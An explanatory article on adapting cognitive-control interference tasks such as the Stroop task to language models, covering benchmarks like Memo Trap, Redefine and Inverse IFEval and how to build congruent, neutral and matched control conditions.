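# Measuring conflict between instructions and habitual completions in language models with methods from cognitive control research

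## What interference tasks measure and how they apply to language models

In an interference task, a person has to give one answer while a stronger habit favours a different one. In the best-known example, the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. Psychologists use these tasks to study cognitive control, the ability to act on a current goal or instruction despite a stronger habit.

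Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can face the same kind of conflict. A user asks for one continuation of a text, but the model's training, or a pattern in the text it has just processed, makes another more likely. Researchers have adapted interference tasks to measure how much the habitual continuation interferes with following the request. The adapted tasks use the design and most of the vocabulary of the human tests, but that alone does not show that findings about people apply to models.

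### Stroop's task and two relatives

When the word "red" is printed in blue ink, someone asked to name the ink colour should say "blue", but years of reading favour "red". In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) asked 100 students to name the ink colours of words like this as fast as they could. They took 110.3 seconds on average for a hundred words, 74% longer than the 63.3 seconds they took to name the colours of a hundred plain squares. Ink colour interfered much less with reading. In a companion experiment, 70 students read the words aloud, and conflicting ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per hundred words, which Stroop did not regard as a reliable difference.

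In *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, MacLeod (1991) repeated both experiments with almost the same results. He also pointed out that, contrary to common belief, Stroop never used words printed in their own colour and that he timed whole cards rather than single words. Modern versions usually show one word at a time on a screen and include words shown in their own colour.

In the flanker task, people respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore its neighbours. *Response Requirements Shape the Spatial Coding of Location-Specific Adjustments to Conflict Frequency* (Wühr and Heuer, 2026) gives an example in which people press a right key for A or B and a left key for C or D. They respond faster to AABAA than to AACAA, where the outer letters are assigned to the wrong key. In the Simon task, people press a left or right key according to the colour of a stimulus that appears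 on the left or right of the screen. Its location is irrelevant, yet they respond faster when it appears on the same side as the correct key.

The source of the conflict differs among these tasks. According to Wühr and Heuer, Stroop and Simon conflicts come from heavily practised, possibly even hard-wired, associations, whereas flanker letters prompt a particular key press only because the experimenter's instructions link them to that key. They also caution that findings from one conflict task do not always hold in another. Both points matter for language models, in which a habit can come from months of training or from a few lines of text.

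### Congruent, incongruent and neutral items

An item is incongruent when habit and instruction give different answers (the word "red" in blue ink) and congruent when they give the same answer ("red" in red ink). A neutral item, such as a row of Xs in red ink, evokes no relevant habit. The congruency effect is performance on congruent items minus performance on incongruent items. For response times, where lower is better, researchers reverse the subtraction so that a positive number still means worse performance on incongruent items. Neutral items let researchers split the effect into interference, which is the loss on incongruent items relative to neutral ones, and facilitation, which is the gain on congruent items relative to neutral ones.

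Stroop's 110.3 seconds is hard to interpret alone, because a person could be that slow from poor eyesight, slow speech or little practice with colour names. Subtracting the time for plain squares removes the effect of whatever the two cards have in common and leaves the extra time caused by the conflicting words. MacLeod found that this difference was the most common score for the test, well ahead of various more complicated formulas.

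The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose one model answers 62% of congruent items and 60% of incongruent items correctly, and another answers 99% and 80% correctly. The second model is much better on incongruent items, but it also has a much larger congruency effect, 19 points against 2. The first model is poor at the task overall, and habit has little to do with its errors. Someone choosing a model for practical use might well care more about accuracy on incongruent items, but that accuracy alone does not measure susceptibility to habit.

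Neutral items are hard to design. Smith and Ulrich (2023), in *The neutral condition in conflict tasks*, describe two approaches: leave out anything that favours a response, or include something that favours both responses equally, such as a double-headed arrow in a flanker task built from arrows. The first approach can remove too much. In the original flanker experiment, people responded even faster to a letter on its own than to a congruent row, presumably because a lone letter is an easier display. Smith and Ulrich also found that neutral response times tend to be closer to congruent response times than to incongruent ones, so an experimenter without neutral items cannot estimate interference by halving the congruency effect.

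Congruent items are also hard to interpret, because habit alone produces the right answer. MacLeod and MacDonald, in *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, put typical facilitation at 20 milliseconds or less, against 100 or more for interference. They suspect that even this small gain comes partly from people reading the word by mistake, an error that can't be detected on a congruent item. They cite experiments in which bilingual people responded "red" faster when the word "red" was in red ink, but slower when the French "rouge" was in red ink. If agreement in meaning were what helped, "rouge" should have helped too. The ambiguity is worse for a language model, which could ignore the instruction completely and still score perfectly on congruent items, so a high score on them is no evidence that it followed the instruction.

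### Automaticity as a matter of degree

An older account divided mental processes into automatic ones, which are fast and need no attention, and controlled ones, which are slow and require it. It classed reading as automatic and colour naming as controlled, which explained why words interfere with naming colours more than colours interfere with reading words. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar undermined this account in 1988 by showing that colour naming can behave like either kind of process.

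Their participants learned to call four arbitrary shapes by colour names and practised for 20 days on shapes shown in white. At intervals the experimenters presented the shapes in conflicting colours, for instance a shape called "blue" in green, and asked for either the shape's name or the colour. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, summarise what happened:

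- After one day (72 trials per shape), naming a shape took over 100 milliseconds longer than naming a colour. Colours interfered with shape naming, and shapes had no effect on colour naming. By the old criteria, colour naming was now the automatic process.
- After five days (504 trials per shape), each interfered with the other.
- After 20 days (2,520 trials per shape), shape naming was slightly the faster of the two, and shapes interfered strongly with colour naming. Colours had little or no effect on shape naming; published summaries differ on which.

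Stroop had seen something similar on a smaller scale. Eight days of practice at naming conflicting ink colors cut students' time for 50 words from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. It also raised their time to read 50 words in conflicting ink from 19.4 to 34.8 seconds, though this fell to 22.0 by the following day. Stroop concluded that reviving an old association is easier than strengthening a new one against it.

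Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to explain how practice could make word reading interfere with colour naming. It has one pathway for ink colours and another for words, and the two meet at output units for the responses "red" and "green". They trained it on words about ten times as often as on colours, and never on conflicting pairs. Training strengthened the connections in both pathways, but more in the word pathway.

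The instruction enters through separate "task demand" units, one for naming colours and one for reading words. Each intermediate unit in the pathways has a fixed negative bias of about −4, so it barely responds. Switching on a task demand unit cancels that bias in the pathway for that task. An instruction to name colours therefore boosts the weaker pathway.

A unit with net input x has activation 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which runs from 0 to 1. In the trained network, the word "red" sends an input of 2.63 to its intermediate unit. When the task is to name colours, nothing cancels that unit's bias of −4, so its net input is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and its activation settles at 0.20. Red ink sends a weaker input, 2.20, to its own unit, but that unit's bias is cancelled, so its activation reaches 0.90. The colour therefore determines the response, but the word's 0.20 still reaches the output over strong connections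 and delays the response when the word conflicts with the ink. When the task is reading, the unattended colour unit reaches only 0.14 and its onward connections are weaker, so colours barely affect reading.

To simulate the shape experiment, Cohen and colleagues added an untrained pathway for shapes and gave it as many practice trials per shape as people had received. The network reproduced the reversal. Colour naming interfered with shape naming at the start of this simulation, whereas in the earlier one words had interfered with colour naming. The colour pathway had not changed between the simulations, so the direction of interference depends on the relative strength of the competing pathways. However, the network named shapes far too slowly early in practice to fit the human data until the researchers added an extra, slower route to represent deliberate strategies.

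Relative strength also explains interference better than the rival idea that the faster process reaches the response first. If only speed mattered, showing the colour well before the word should make the colour interfere with reading, but a head start of 400 milliseconds had no such effect in the experiments Cohen and colleagues discuss. MacLeod and MacDonald add that people read words printed upside down and backwards more slowly than they name the ink colour, yet these words interfere with colour naming as much as normally printed words do.

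### Language models and their habits

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the model selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training begins with next-token prediction on a large body of text. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's connection strengths to make that token more likely.

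A model with only this training is a base model. It continues a request the same way it continues any other text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests paired with good responses, and usually also by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Most chatbots run on instruction-tuned models.

Researchers often record the logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, instead of the probability itself. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 becomes 0, 0.5 becomes −0.69, and 0.01 becomes −4.6. When a word consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the log-probabilities add up. This matters because two candidate answers may split into different numbers of tokens.

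The habitual answer is the one a model favours when no instruction opposes it. A trained habit comes from the model's training and is present in every conversation. For example, a proverb may have appeared thousands of times in training with the same ending. A context habit comes from a pattern in the model's current input and disappears when that text is gone. If twenty questions in a row have the answer "yes", another "yes" may become more likely whatever the next question is.

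Language models learn to follow instructions from training, just as they learn habits, and this is especially true of instruction-tuned models. A test therefore sets one learned tendency against another. The older division into automatic and controlled processes would be hard to apply here, but the tendencies can easily be described by their relative strength. A model's probabilities are an obvious measure of strength. Speed has no close counterpart, because a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not the habit and the instruction conflict.

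### From ink colours to quotations

Suppose a user asks a model to complete the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". The proverb ends in "fonder", but the instructed answer, meaning the answer that is correct under the instruction, is "heavy". Given similar requests, some models have written the familiar ending instead.

| Part of the design | Stroop task | Quotation task |
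|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Name the ink | End the quote in "heavy" |
| What triggers the habit | The word "red" | "Absence makes the heart grow" |
| Source of the habit | Years of reading | Copies of the proverb in the training text |
| Habitual answer | "Red" | "Fonder" |
| Instructed answer | "Blue" | "Heavy" |
| Congruent item | "Red" in red ink | Same beginning, request for "fonder" |
| Neutral item | Row of Xs in blue ink | A beginning with no stock ending, request for "heavy" |
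| Usual score | Response time | Accuracy or log-probability margin |

The log-probability margin is the log-probability of the instructed answer minus that of the habitual answer, so it is positive when "heavy" is more likely than "fonder". Prior strength is how strongly the model prefers the habitual answer without the opposing instruction. In an invented example, a model without the instruction gives "fonder" a probability of 0.90 and "heavy" 0.001, so it favours "fonder" by log(0.90/0.001), or 6.8. With the instruction, "heavy" rises to 0.60 and "fonder" falls to 0.30, giving a margin of log(0.60/0.30), or 0.69. The instruction has shifted the balance by about 7.5, just enough to make "heavy" the more likely answer. A second model given the instruction might assign "heavy" 0.98 and "fonder" 0.01, a margin of 4.6. Both models answer correctly if they choose the more likely word, so accuracy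 alone would not distinguish them.

Even the tasks themselves do not correspond exactly. A person in a Stroop experiment can try to ignore the word, but the model has to use the beginning of the quote to continue it. The model could also write "fonder" and still follow the request to end with "heavy", as in "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy". Counting "fonder" as an error therefore assumes that the quote stops at the next word.

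Applying an interference task to a language model mainly requires a design that meets three conditions. The model must have the habit, which an experimenter can check by removing the instruction. It must also be able to follow the instruction when no habit competes with it, since otherwise the habit of writing "fonder" doesn't explain its failure to write "heavy". And the congruent and incongruent items should differ only in whether the habit and the instruction agree. If all three conditions hold, a lower score on the incongruent items shows that the habit interfered with following the instruction. This inference is as valid for a model as for a person, and it requires no theory of what happens inside either.

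A congruency effect in a language model does not show that the model resolves the conflict by the same mechanism as people. It does not imply, for example, that the model would adjust after a run of conflicts as people do. In the network of Cohen and colleagues, two pathways work in the same way and differ only in strength, yet one appears automatic and the other controlled. If an account with one kind of process can predict the same pattern of scores as an account with two, the pattern cannot identify the mechanism.

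The fact that this network and a language model are both neural networks whose connections change with training does not settle the matter either. Cohen and colleagues added the task demand units by hand, fixed the strength of their connections, and did not address how a system interprets an instruction. A language model receives the request for "heavy" and the beginning of the proverb as tokens in a single text, and no designer has set aside a unit for the task. Training may have produced something that serves the same function, but finding it would require experiments on the model's internals.

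## Choosing a habit and an instruction that opposes it

The first step in building a test is to choose a habit to oppose. The Stroop task relies on the habit of reading, which nearly every literate adult has. Habits vary more among language models because their training data differ, and developers seldom publish those data in full.

Most published tests oppose one of four kinds of trained habit:

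| Kind of habit | Example request | Habitual answer | Instructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised phrase | End "Absence makes the heart grow" in "heavy" | "Fonder" | "Heavy" |
| Usual meaning of a word or symbol | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 3 | 4 |
| Correcting mistakes | Repeat a sentence that contains the typo "prios" | "Priors" | "Prios" |
| Convention from post-training | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs | A list | One block of prose |

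The first three examples are Memo Trap (936 items), Redefine (1,244 items) and Resisting Correction (7,344 items). All three won the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winners, chosen from 99 submissions.

Each item in these three tasks comes with two fixed answers, one habitual and one instructed. The model is correct if it gives the instructed answer the higher probability, meaning the log-probability margin is positive. Guessing would score 50%, and a score well below that means the model systematically prefers the habitual answer. People find the items easy, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every item in a sample of at least 50 per task.

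### Memorised phrases

A famous phrase triggers a strong habit, often of continuing with one particular word. The opposing instruction requires almost no skill beyond overriding that habit, because the prompt already contains the word to write.

The answer options are the weak point of Memo Trap, because a sentence could continue after "fonder" and still end with the requested word. McKenzie and colleagues raise this objection and suggest adding a full stop to each option to end the sentence there, though the example item in their paper already has the full stops. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) instead let models write freely and check whether the answer ends with the requested word. This method allows longer sentences but gives only a right-or-wrong score, not a log-probability margin.

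The word "quote" in the request is also a problem, because no well-known quotation ends in "heart grow heavy". A model that takes the request literally therefore has some reason to write the real quotation. Asking for a sentence instead of a quote would avoid this.

Memo Trap also contains more than proverbs. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) lists four parts: completing proverbs, translating them, preventing hate speech, and answering multiple-choice questions on the history of science. In one part, the familiar text is harmful, such as the wording of racist Jim Crow laws, and the request is for something positive. A chatbot may avoid the habitual answer there because of its safety training, not because of the instruction. An overall Memo Trap score therefore averages over different kinds of conflict, and the proverbs alone are better suited to studying memorised phrases.

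### Redefined words and symbols

The number of famous phrases is limited, but an experimenter can redefine almost any word. Redefined words also occur in ordinary work. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) cites a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached exhibit. A distributor who must report misuse of the Trademarks has no duty to report misuse of a similar name that isn't in the exhibit.

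The same approach works for code and quantities. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) uses Python programs that swap two built-in functions, `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays text. After the swap, `len(print(x))` displays the length of x, but large models preferred the much more common `print(len(x))`. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gives physical constants and units of measure new values. Larger models did worse on these questions and were more confident in their wrong answers.

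The prompt has to include the new definition. When Wu and Xiao withheld it, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 15% for words in their usual sense. Those errors come from missing information, so they don't measure whether the model can follow a definition that conflicts with habit.

Wording also strongly affects whether models use a new meaning. In translation experiments, *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) replaced "means" with "may mean" in the definitions, and models' use of the supplied meaning fell from 75% to 57%. That drop is a reasonable response to a weaker claim, so it would be wrong to score it as interference from habit. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) found that one later sentence could preserve, weaken or reverse the effect of a redefinition. A test item should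 therefore state the new meaning as a rule and keep the text after it neutral.

A redefinition can also look like a mistake. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short problems in logic and circuit design to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the problems redefine an operator or component. Others are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and the correct response to these is to point out the flaw.

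In one item, AB, which normally means "A and B", is redefined as A + B, which means "A or B". The model must then simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". The answer is B under the usual meaning, but under the new one the expression becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true, so the answer is 1. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B. This error is more informative than an arbitrary one because B is the answer a model would give if it followed the habit.

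Another item states that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate does the opposite, so Claude rejected the statement and used the standard definition. Thota and colleagues count this as a failure if the scoring requires models to follow the prompt's definition. But another prompt in the same test presents a false law of logic, A + AB = B, which models are supposed to reject. A model has to work out which false-looking statements are new rules and which are errors, and the NAND item gives little indication of which kind it contains.

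Of the seven items with redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT each answered six correctly (85.7%) and Gemini answered five (71.4%). The paper describes this as the category with the lowest accuracy for all three models, but by its own figures ChatGPT scored slightly lower on ambiguous hardware questions, and Claude and Gemini each scored as low on questions with missing information. The study shows that capable models sometimes ignored an explicit definition, but seven items are far too few to estimate how often.

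### Corrections the model is told not to make

Each Resisting Correction prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input and a few examples of sentences copied exactly. The final sentence to copy contains something unusual, such as a typo, a changed word in a famous quote or a plural in place of a singular. In the example from the table, the sentence is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt ends partway through the copy, after "follow", and the model must assign a higher probability to "prios" than to "priors".

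Almost any text can supply sentences with a typo for the model to copy exactly, and the instructed answer always appears in the prompt. The same sentence without the typo makes a natural congruent item. The conflict between copying a typo and correcting it also matters to anyone who wants a model to transcribe a document faithfully.

The copied examples complicate the result, though, because they set up a context habit of exact repetition, which favours the instructed answer. A model could therefore score well by continuing the pattern and ignoring the instruction. A typo may also split into more tokens than the correct word, which can lower its probability even if the model has no habit of correcting typos. Finally, someone who asks for a sentence to be repeated may be happy to have a typo fixed, so an instruction to copy the text "including any mistakes" would be clearer.

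### Larger and newer models

In the contest, larger models often did worse on all three tasks. McKenzie and colleagues tested several series of models, each with the same basic design at different sizes. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with size in most series, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the results were noisier, but the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. On Resisting Correction, only DeepMind's Chinchilla series did better at its largest size than at its smallest. Performance on this task declined more steeply in some instruction-tuned series, which surprised the researchers because instruction tuning was supposed to make models better at following instructions.

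Their explanation is that larger models learn the training text more thoroughly and then rely more on it and less on the prompt. The contest's winners were chosen for showing this decline, however, so they are a poor guide to how model size affects habits in general.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same items with the same scoring on PaLM, a series of Google models. The largest PaLM model was larger than any in the contest. B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

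| Task (accuracy, %) | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |

As models got larger, accuracy on Redefine kept falling, while accuracy on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction fell and then partly recovered, which Wei and colleagues call a U-shaped pattern. To explain it, they suggest that each item contains an easier "distractor" task, such as reciting the famous quote. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do what the prompt asks. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

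The smallest model's score on Memo Trap fits that account. It is 54.6%, close to chance, as expected if the model had neither memorised the phrases nor learned to interpret the request. The model was trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the others were trained on 780 billion. The drop from 54.6% to 33.5% may therefore show a habit forming without any loss of control.

Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap, from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 82.7% to 98.4% on Resisting Correction. One example is very unlikely to have erased the habit. It may have clarified the task, in which case some of the original errors were misunderstandings, or it may have strengthened the instruction.

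The strongest current models have nearly solved Redefine. In November 2026, Wu and Xiao reported that GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of the items and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinitions, both models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they had the habit and overrode it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 63.0%, but the paper reports the test without redefinitions for the two GPT models only, so that lower score is harder to interpret. These models generated their answers, so their scores are not strictly comparable with PaLM's.

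Smaller models still make mistakes on Memo Trap. Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using a method that compares a model's predictions under the real request with its predictions under an altered one and then amplifies the difference. Accuracy rose when the altered request named a different ending, so the models got some items wrong without the method.

### Conventions learned in post-training

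Chatbots also habitually follow conventions of presentation and helpfulness, such as answering in bullet points or adding comments to code. These are the habits users are most likely to encounter. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around them, and it includes the fitness request in the first table.

The researchers reversed conventions they had noticed in post-training data to get eight categories of instruction. Specialists wrote the first questions, which went into the set only if every reviewer approved. Language models then generated more, and experts checked these and wrote a scoring guide for each. The final set has 506 questions each in Chinese and English, across 23 subject areas. Other language models grade the answers. Their agreement with human-verified scores rose from 88% to 98% after the researchers chose a grader and a prompt format for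 each category.

The table gives English scores for OpenAI's o3 at its high setting, which came first overall, and for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, an open model that answers without a separate reasoning stage.

| Category | What a typical item involves | o3 (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Correction | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 56.7 | 34.8 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typos | 88.4 | 35.7 |
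| Code without Comments | Working code with no comments | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | Advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 68.4 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Ten easy questions, only five to get right | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| Instructional Induction | A problem that resembles a classic one with a stock solution | 70.6 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | Instructions that change partway through | 84.6 | 59.3 |
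| Counterfactual Answering | An answer that accepts a premise contrary to fact | 82.1 | 51.9 |

Overall, o3 scored 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. A smaller Qwen3 model had the lowest scores, 30.4% and 31.4%. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better.

The categories differ in more than the habit they oppose. Writing three sentences with one, two and three typos requires counting as well as deliberate misspelling. Question Correction barely involves an opposing instruction. In one item, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question is how many they assemble together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The prompt contains no instruction to question the options, so a model that picks the nearest one has arguably followed the prompt.

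Qwen3 scored slightly higher than o3 on code without comments but far lower in most other categories. An overall score doesn't show this difference, and treating that score as a measure of some general ability to resist habit would be a mistake.

Assuming the habit is also a problem, because a convention that is common in post-training data may not be a habit of every model, and developers can change it with each release. *ReFormBench* (2026) first lets each model answer a question without any format requirement, then asks it to change the format it chose. It describes a similar precaution in Harness-IF, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents, which observes the agent's behaviour without the rule before testing whether it follows the rule. Both approaches take more work than a fixed list of requests, but they observe the model's behaviour directly instead of relying on a guess about its training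 data.

### What a low score leaves open

Qwen3's score of 35.7% on deliberate typos could mean that a habit of correct spelling interfered, or that the model lost count. Separating these explanations would require a task with the same counting but no opposing habit, such as writing three sentences that contain one, two and three names of colours. Inverse IFEval has no such matched condition. Zhang and colleagues compare its rankings with those from IFEval, an older benchmark of ordinary instructions. Of 15 models, Qwen3 ranked fifth on IFEval and last on Inverse IFEval. But the two benchmarks use different questions that may require different skills, so the fall in rank does not isolate the effect of habit.

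The prize tasks and the study by Thota and colleagues have the same weakness. Even a score far below chance does not show that habit overrode an instruction the model understood, because a model that failed to understand the instruction would also give the habitual answer.

Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, come closer to a proper comparison. They gave 13 models the opening of each of 100 Italian proverbs, with four false endings and the option "none of the other answers", which was always correct. In a second version they added the true ending, and in a third they asked for the ending without giving options. GPT-4o completed 88 proverbs and chose the true ending 92 times when it was available, but chose "none" only 64 times when the true ending was missing. Llama 4 Maverick also completed 88, but chose the true ending 75 times and "none" only 6 times.

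These models had clearly memorised the proverbs. But the correct answer is a proverb ending in one multiple-choice version and "none" in the other, so a general bias against choosing "none" would produce the same drop. The errors don't look much like recitation either. For 12 of the 13 models, the most common wrong choice was a literal paraphrase of the true ending, like "at higher volume compared to speech" for "louder than words".

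A matched condition would keep the task the same and remove only the conflict, as *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) does for redefined words by pairing each item with a neutral version. Such a condition is much easier to build for some habits than for others. Redefined words are probably the best starting point for measuring interference, since they are plentiful and can have one-word answers. Post-training conventions are better for learning how a chatbot will handle real requests, though scoring is messier.

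Whatever the habit, a few checks are worth making before writing hundreds of items:

- Remove the instruction and record how often each model gives the habitual answer. If it rarely does, there is no habit to oppose.
- Write down the habitual answer in advance, so that it can be told apart from other errors. A single word is best if log-probabilities are available.
- State the instruction as a firm rule that a reader could not mistake for an error or a suggestion.
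- Look for any other skill the item requires, such as counting, and make sure that a version without the habit would require it too.
- Decide where the answer ends and whether a longer answer can still be correct.
- Prefer new items to published ones, which may have been in the model's training data.
- Use enough items that one answer cannot move the score by several points.

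## Building the matched control condition

Suppose a prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", and the model leans towards "hospital". The model's usual association between doctors and hospitals may be the cause, but "hospital" might also be more likely for unrelated reasons, such as being more common in the training text. A matched control condition can distinguish these explanations by using the same prompt with "doctor" replaced by a word that has no particular link to hospitals. The difference between the two results is the interference.

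*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* tests 176 redefined words in this way, and the doctor example comes from it.

### What to keep fixed and what to change

In this example the instructed answer is "forest" and the habitual answer is "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word of weak meaning, such as "class", in both the definition and the question. Everything else stays the same, including the two candidate answers.

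The control prompt must use the same two answers as the conflict prompt. Suppose "hospital" has a general advantage of *a* over "forest", the definition favours "forest" by *b*, and the habit that "doctor" triggers favours "hospital" by *c*. The log-probability margin of "forest" over "hospital" is then *b* − *a* − *c* in the conflict prompt and *b* − *a* in the control prompt. Subtracting the conflict margin from the control margin leaves *c*, the interference. If the control used a different pair of answers, *a* would not cancel.

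Each answer must also split into the same tokens in both conditions, because an extra token usually lowers a word's total log-probability. Using the same words does not guarantee this, because many models split a word differently after a space than after a quotation mark. The punctuation just before the answer should therefore match too.

The definition and the question should keep the same wording in both conditions because wording affects *b*, the strength of the instruction. As the previous section described, changing "means" to "may mean" made models use a new meaning less often. A difference of a token or two in prompt length matters less, but using a control word with as many tokens as "doctor" avoids it.

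The calculation still assumes that the definition works equally well for "doctor" and for "class", and matching cannot guarantee that. *The loci of Stroop effects* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2021) cites the general rule that a baseline should differ from the critical condition only in the component under test, but two different words always differ in more than one way.

An alternative is to keep the word that triggers the habit and change the text that determines the right answer. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans", which can be about a secret or actual beans. An opening passage describes either a team guarding a product launch or a warehouse full of dried beans. The sentence and the answer options are identical in both versions, so a general preference for one option helps in one version and hurts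 in the other. But one passage fits the model's habitual reading and the other conflicts with it, so the design compares congruent and incongruent items without a neutral condition.

### Congruent or neutral

A congruency effect alone does not show how much of it is interference and how much is facilitation. An experiment in *The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task* (Curtis, De Wit and Kinoshita, 2026) shows that the total can mislead. In the standard task, 53 students pressed a key to identify the colour a word was shown in. In the "primed" version, the word first appeared in white, and then a row of coloured Xs replaced it. The neutral items used words unrelated to colour, such as "press".

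| Response time (ms) | Standard task | Primed task |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 671 | 587 |
| Neutral | 688 | 641 |
| Incongruent | 766 | 664 |
| Facilitation | 17 | 54 |
| Interference | 78 | 23 |
| Congruency effect | 95 | 77 |

The two tasks produce fairly similar congruency effects, but the effect is mostly interference in the standard task and mostly facilitation in the primed task. Without neutral items, an experimenter might easily have concluded that the tasks measure much the same thing.

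The same uncertainty affects tests of language models. In a text version of the Stroop task, *CogBattery* (2026) found that models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent items to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The word influenced the models far more than it influenced people, but we can't tell from these two conditions how much of the models' 37-point drop is interference. If the models named only 60% of colours correctly with a neutral word, most of the drop would come from the word helping on congruent items.

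Some researchers prefer not to separate facilitation from interference. *The Stroop legacy* recommends reporting only the overall effect, because facilitation is small and its reliability is in doubt, and because it is unclear whether the two share a mechanism. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether the word affects responses. But a claim that habit makes an instruction harder to follow needs a neutral baseline, because it is a claim about interference.

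In Stroop research on people, the choice of baseline has changed the conclusions. In one version of the task, red and blue share a response key, so when the word "blue" appears in red ink, the word and the ink call for the same key. People still respond more slowly than they do to "blue" in blue ink, which looked like evidence that conflicting meanings interfere even when the responses agree. As Martinon, Ferrand and colleagues recount in *Distributional Analyses reveal the Polymorphic Nature of the Stroop Interference Effect*, a 2014 study added neutral words and found no difference between them and the same-key items. The slowdown could therefore have come entirely from people responding faster when the word and ink match. A later study did find that same-key items were slower than neutral words. Martinon and colleagues found this difference in three of four experiments, but only among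 slower responses.

### What counts as neutral

Researchers have used unrelated words, rows of Xs, invented words, symbols and patches of colour as neutral items in the Stroop task, and still disagree about which are best. When people answer aloud, they often name the colour of a row of Xs faster than the colour of an unrelated word. Xs therefore make interference look larger and facilitation look smaller than unrelated words do.

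When most items are strings of repeated letters, people sometimes respond more slowly even to congruent words than to the strings, and the difference disappears when unrelated words replace the strings. One explanation is that any word prompts people to read, which competes with naming colours whatever the word means. A rival explanation is that words, unlike strings of repeated letters, can be pronounced. Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2023), in *Onset complexity and task conflict in the Stroop task*, tested this by varying how complex the words' opening sounds were, and found strong evidence that it made no difference to the slowdown. However, Sohrabi and West (2025), in *The Fragility of the Reverse Facilitation Effect in the Stroop Task*, point out that the slowdown has not replicated consistently, and they reproduce it in a simulation with no mechanism for detecting conflict. Curtis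 and colleagues regard the choice of neutral items as unresolved, though it seems to matter less when people respond by pressing keys.

Even when control words are unrelated to colour, how often each one appears in each ink colour can affect response times. In *Disentangling Genuine Semantic Stroop Effects in Reading from Contingency Effects*, Lorentz, McKibben and colleagues (2016) used nine colours and equal numbers of congruent and incongruent items, so "blue" had to appear in blue ink eight times for every time it appeared in each other colour. People can learn such pairings and respond faster to the frequent ones, so the researchers gave the neutral words the same pattern. Average response times were 660 milliseconds for congruent items, 699 for frequent neutral pairings, 764 for rare neutral pairings and 810 for incongruent items.

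With only the frequent pairings as a baseline, interference would be 111 milliseconds and facilitation 39. With only the rare pairings, interference would be 46 and facilitation 104. Comparing each condition with neutral pairings of the same frequency gives 46 milliseconds of interference and 39 of facilitation. The remaining 65 milliseconds of the congruency effect come from the frequency of the pairings. A language model can learn pairings like these when it receives many items in the same prompt, but not when it receives each item in a separate prompt.

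The dispute about rows of Xs has a closer parallel in tests of models. A prompt could define "xxxx" as "forest", but a model may treat "xxxx" as a blank to fill in. That would make the definition unusually easy to follow and exaggerate the interference measured for "doctor". Generic words like "thing" and "item", which *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* uses for some of its test items, may cause a milder form of the same problem because people often use them as stand-ins.

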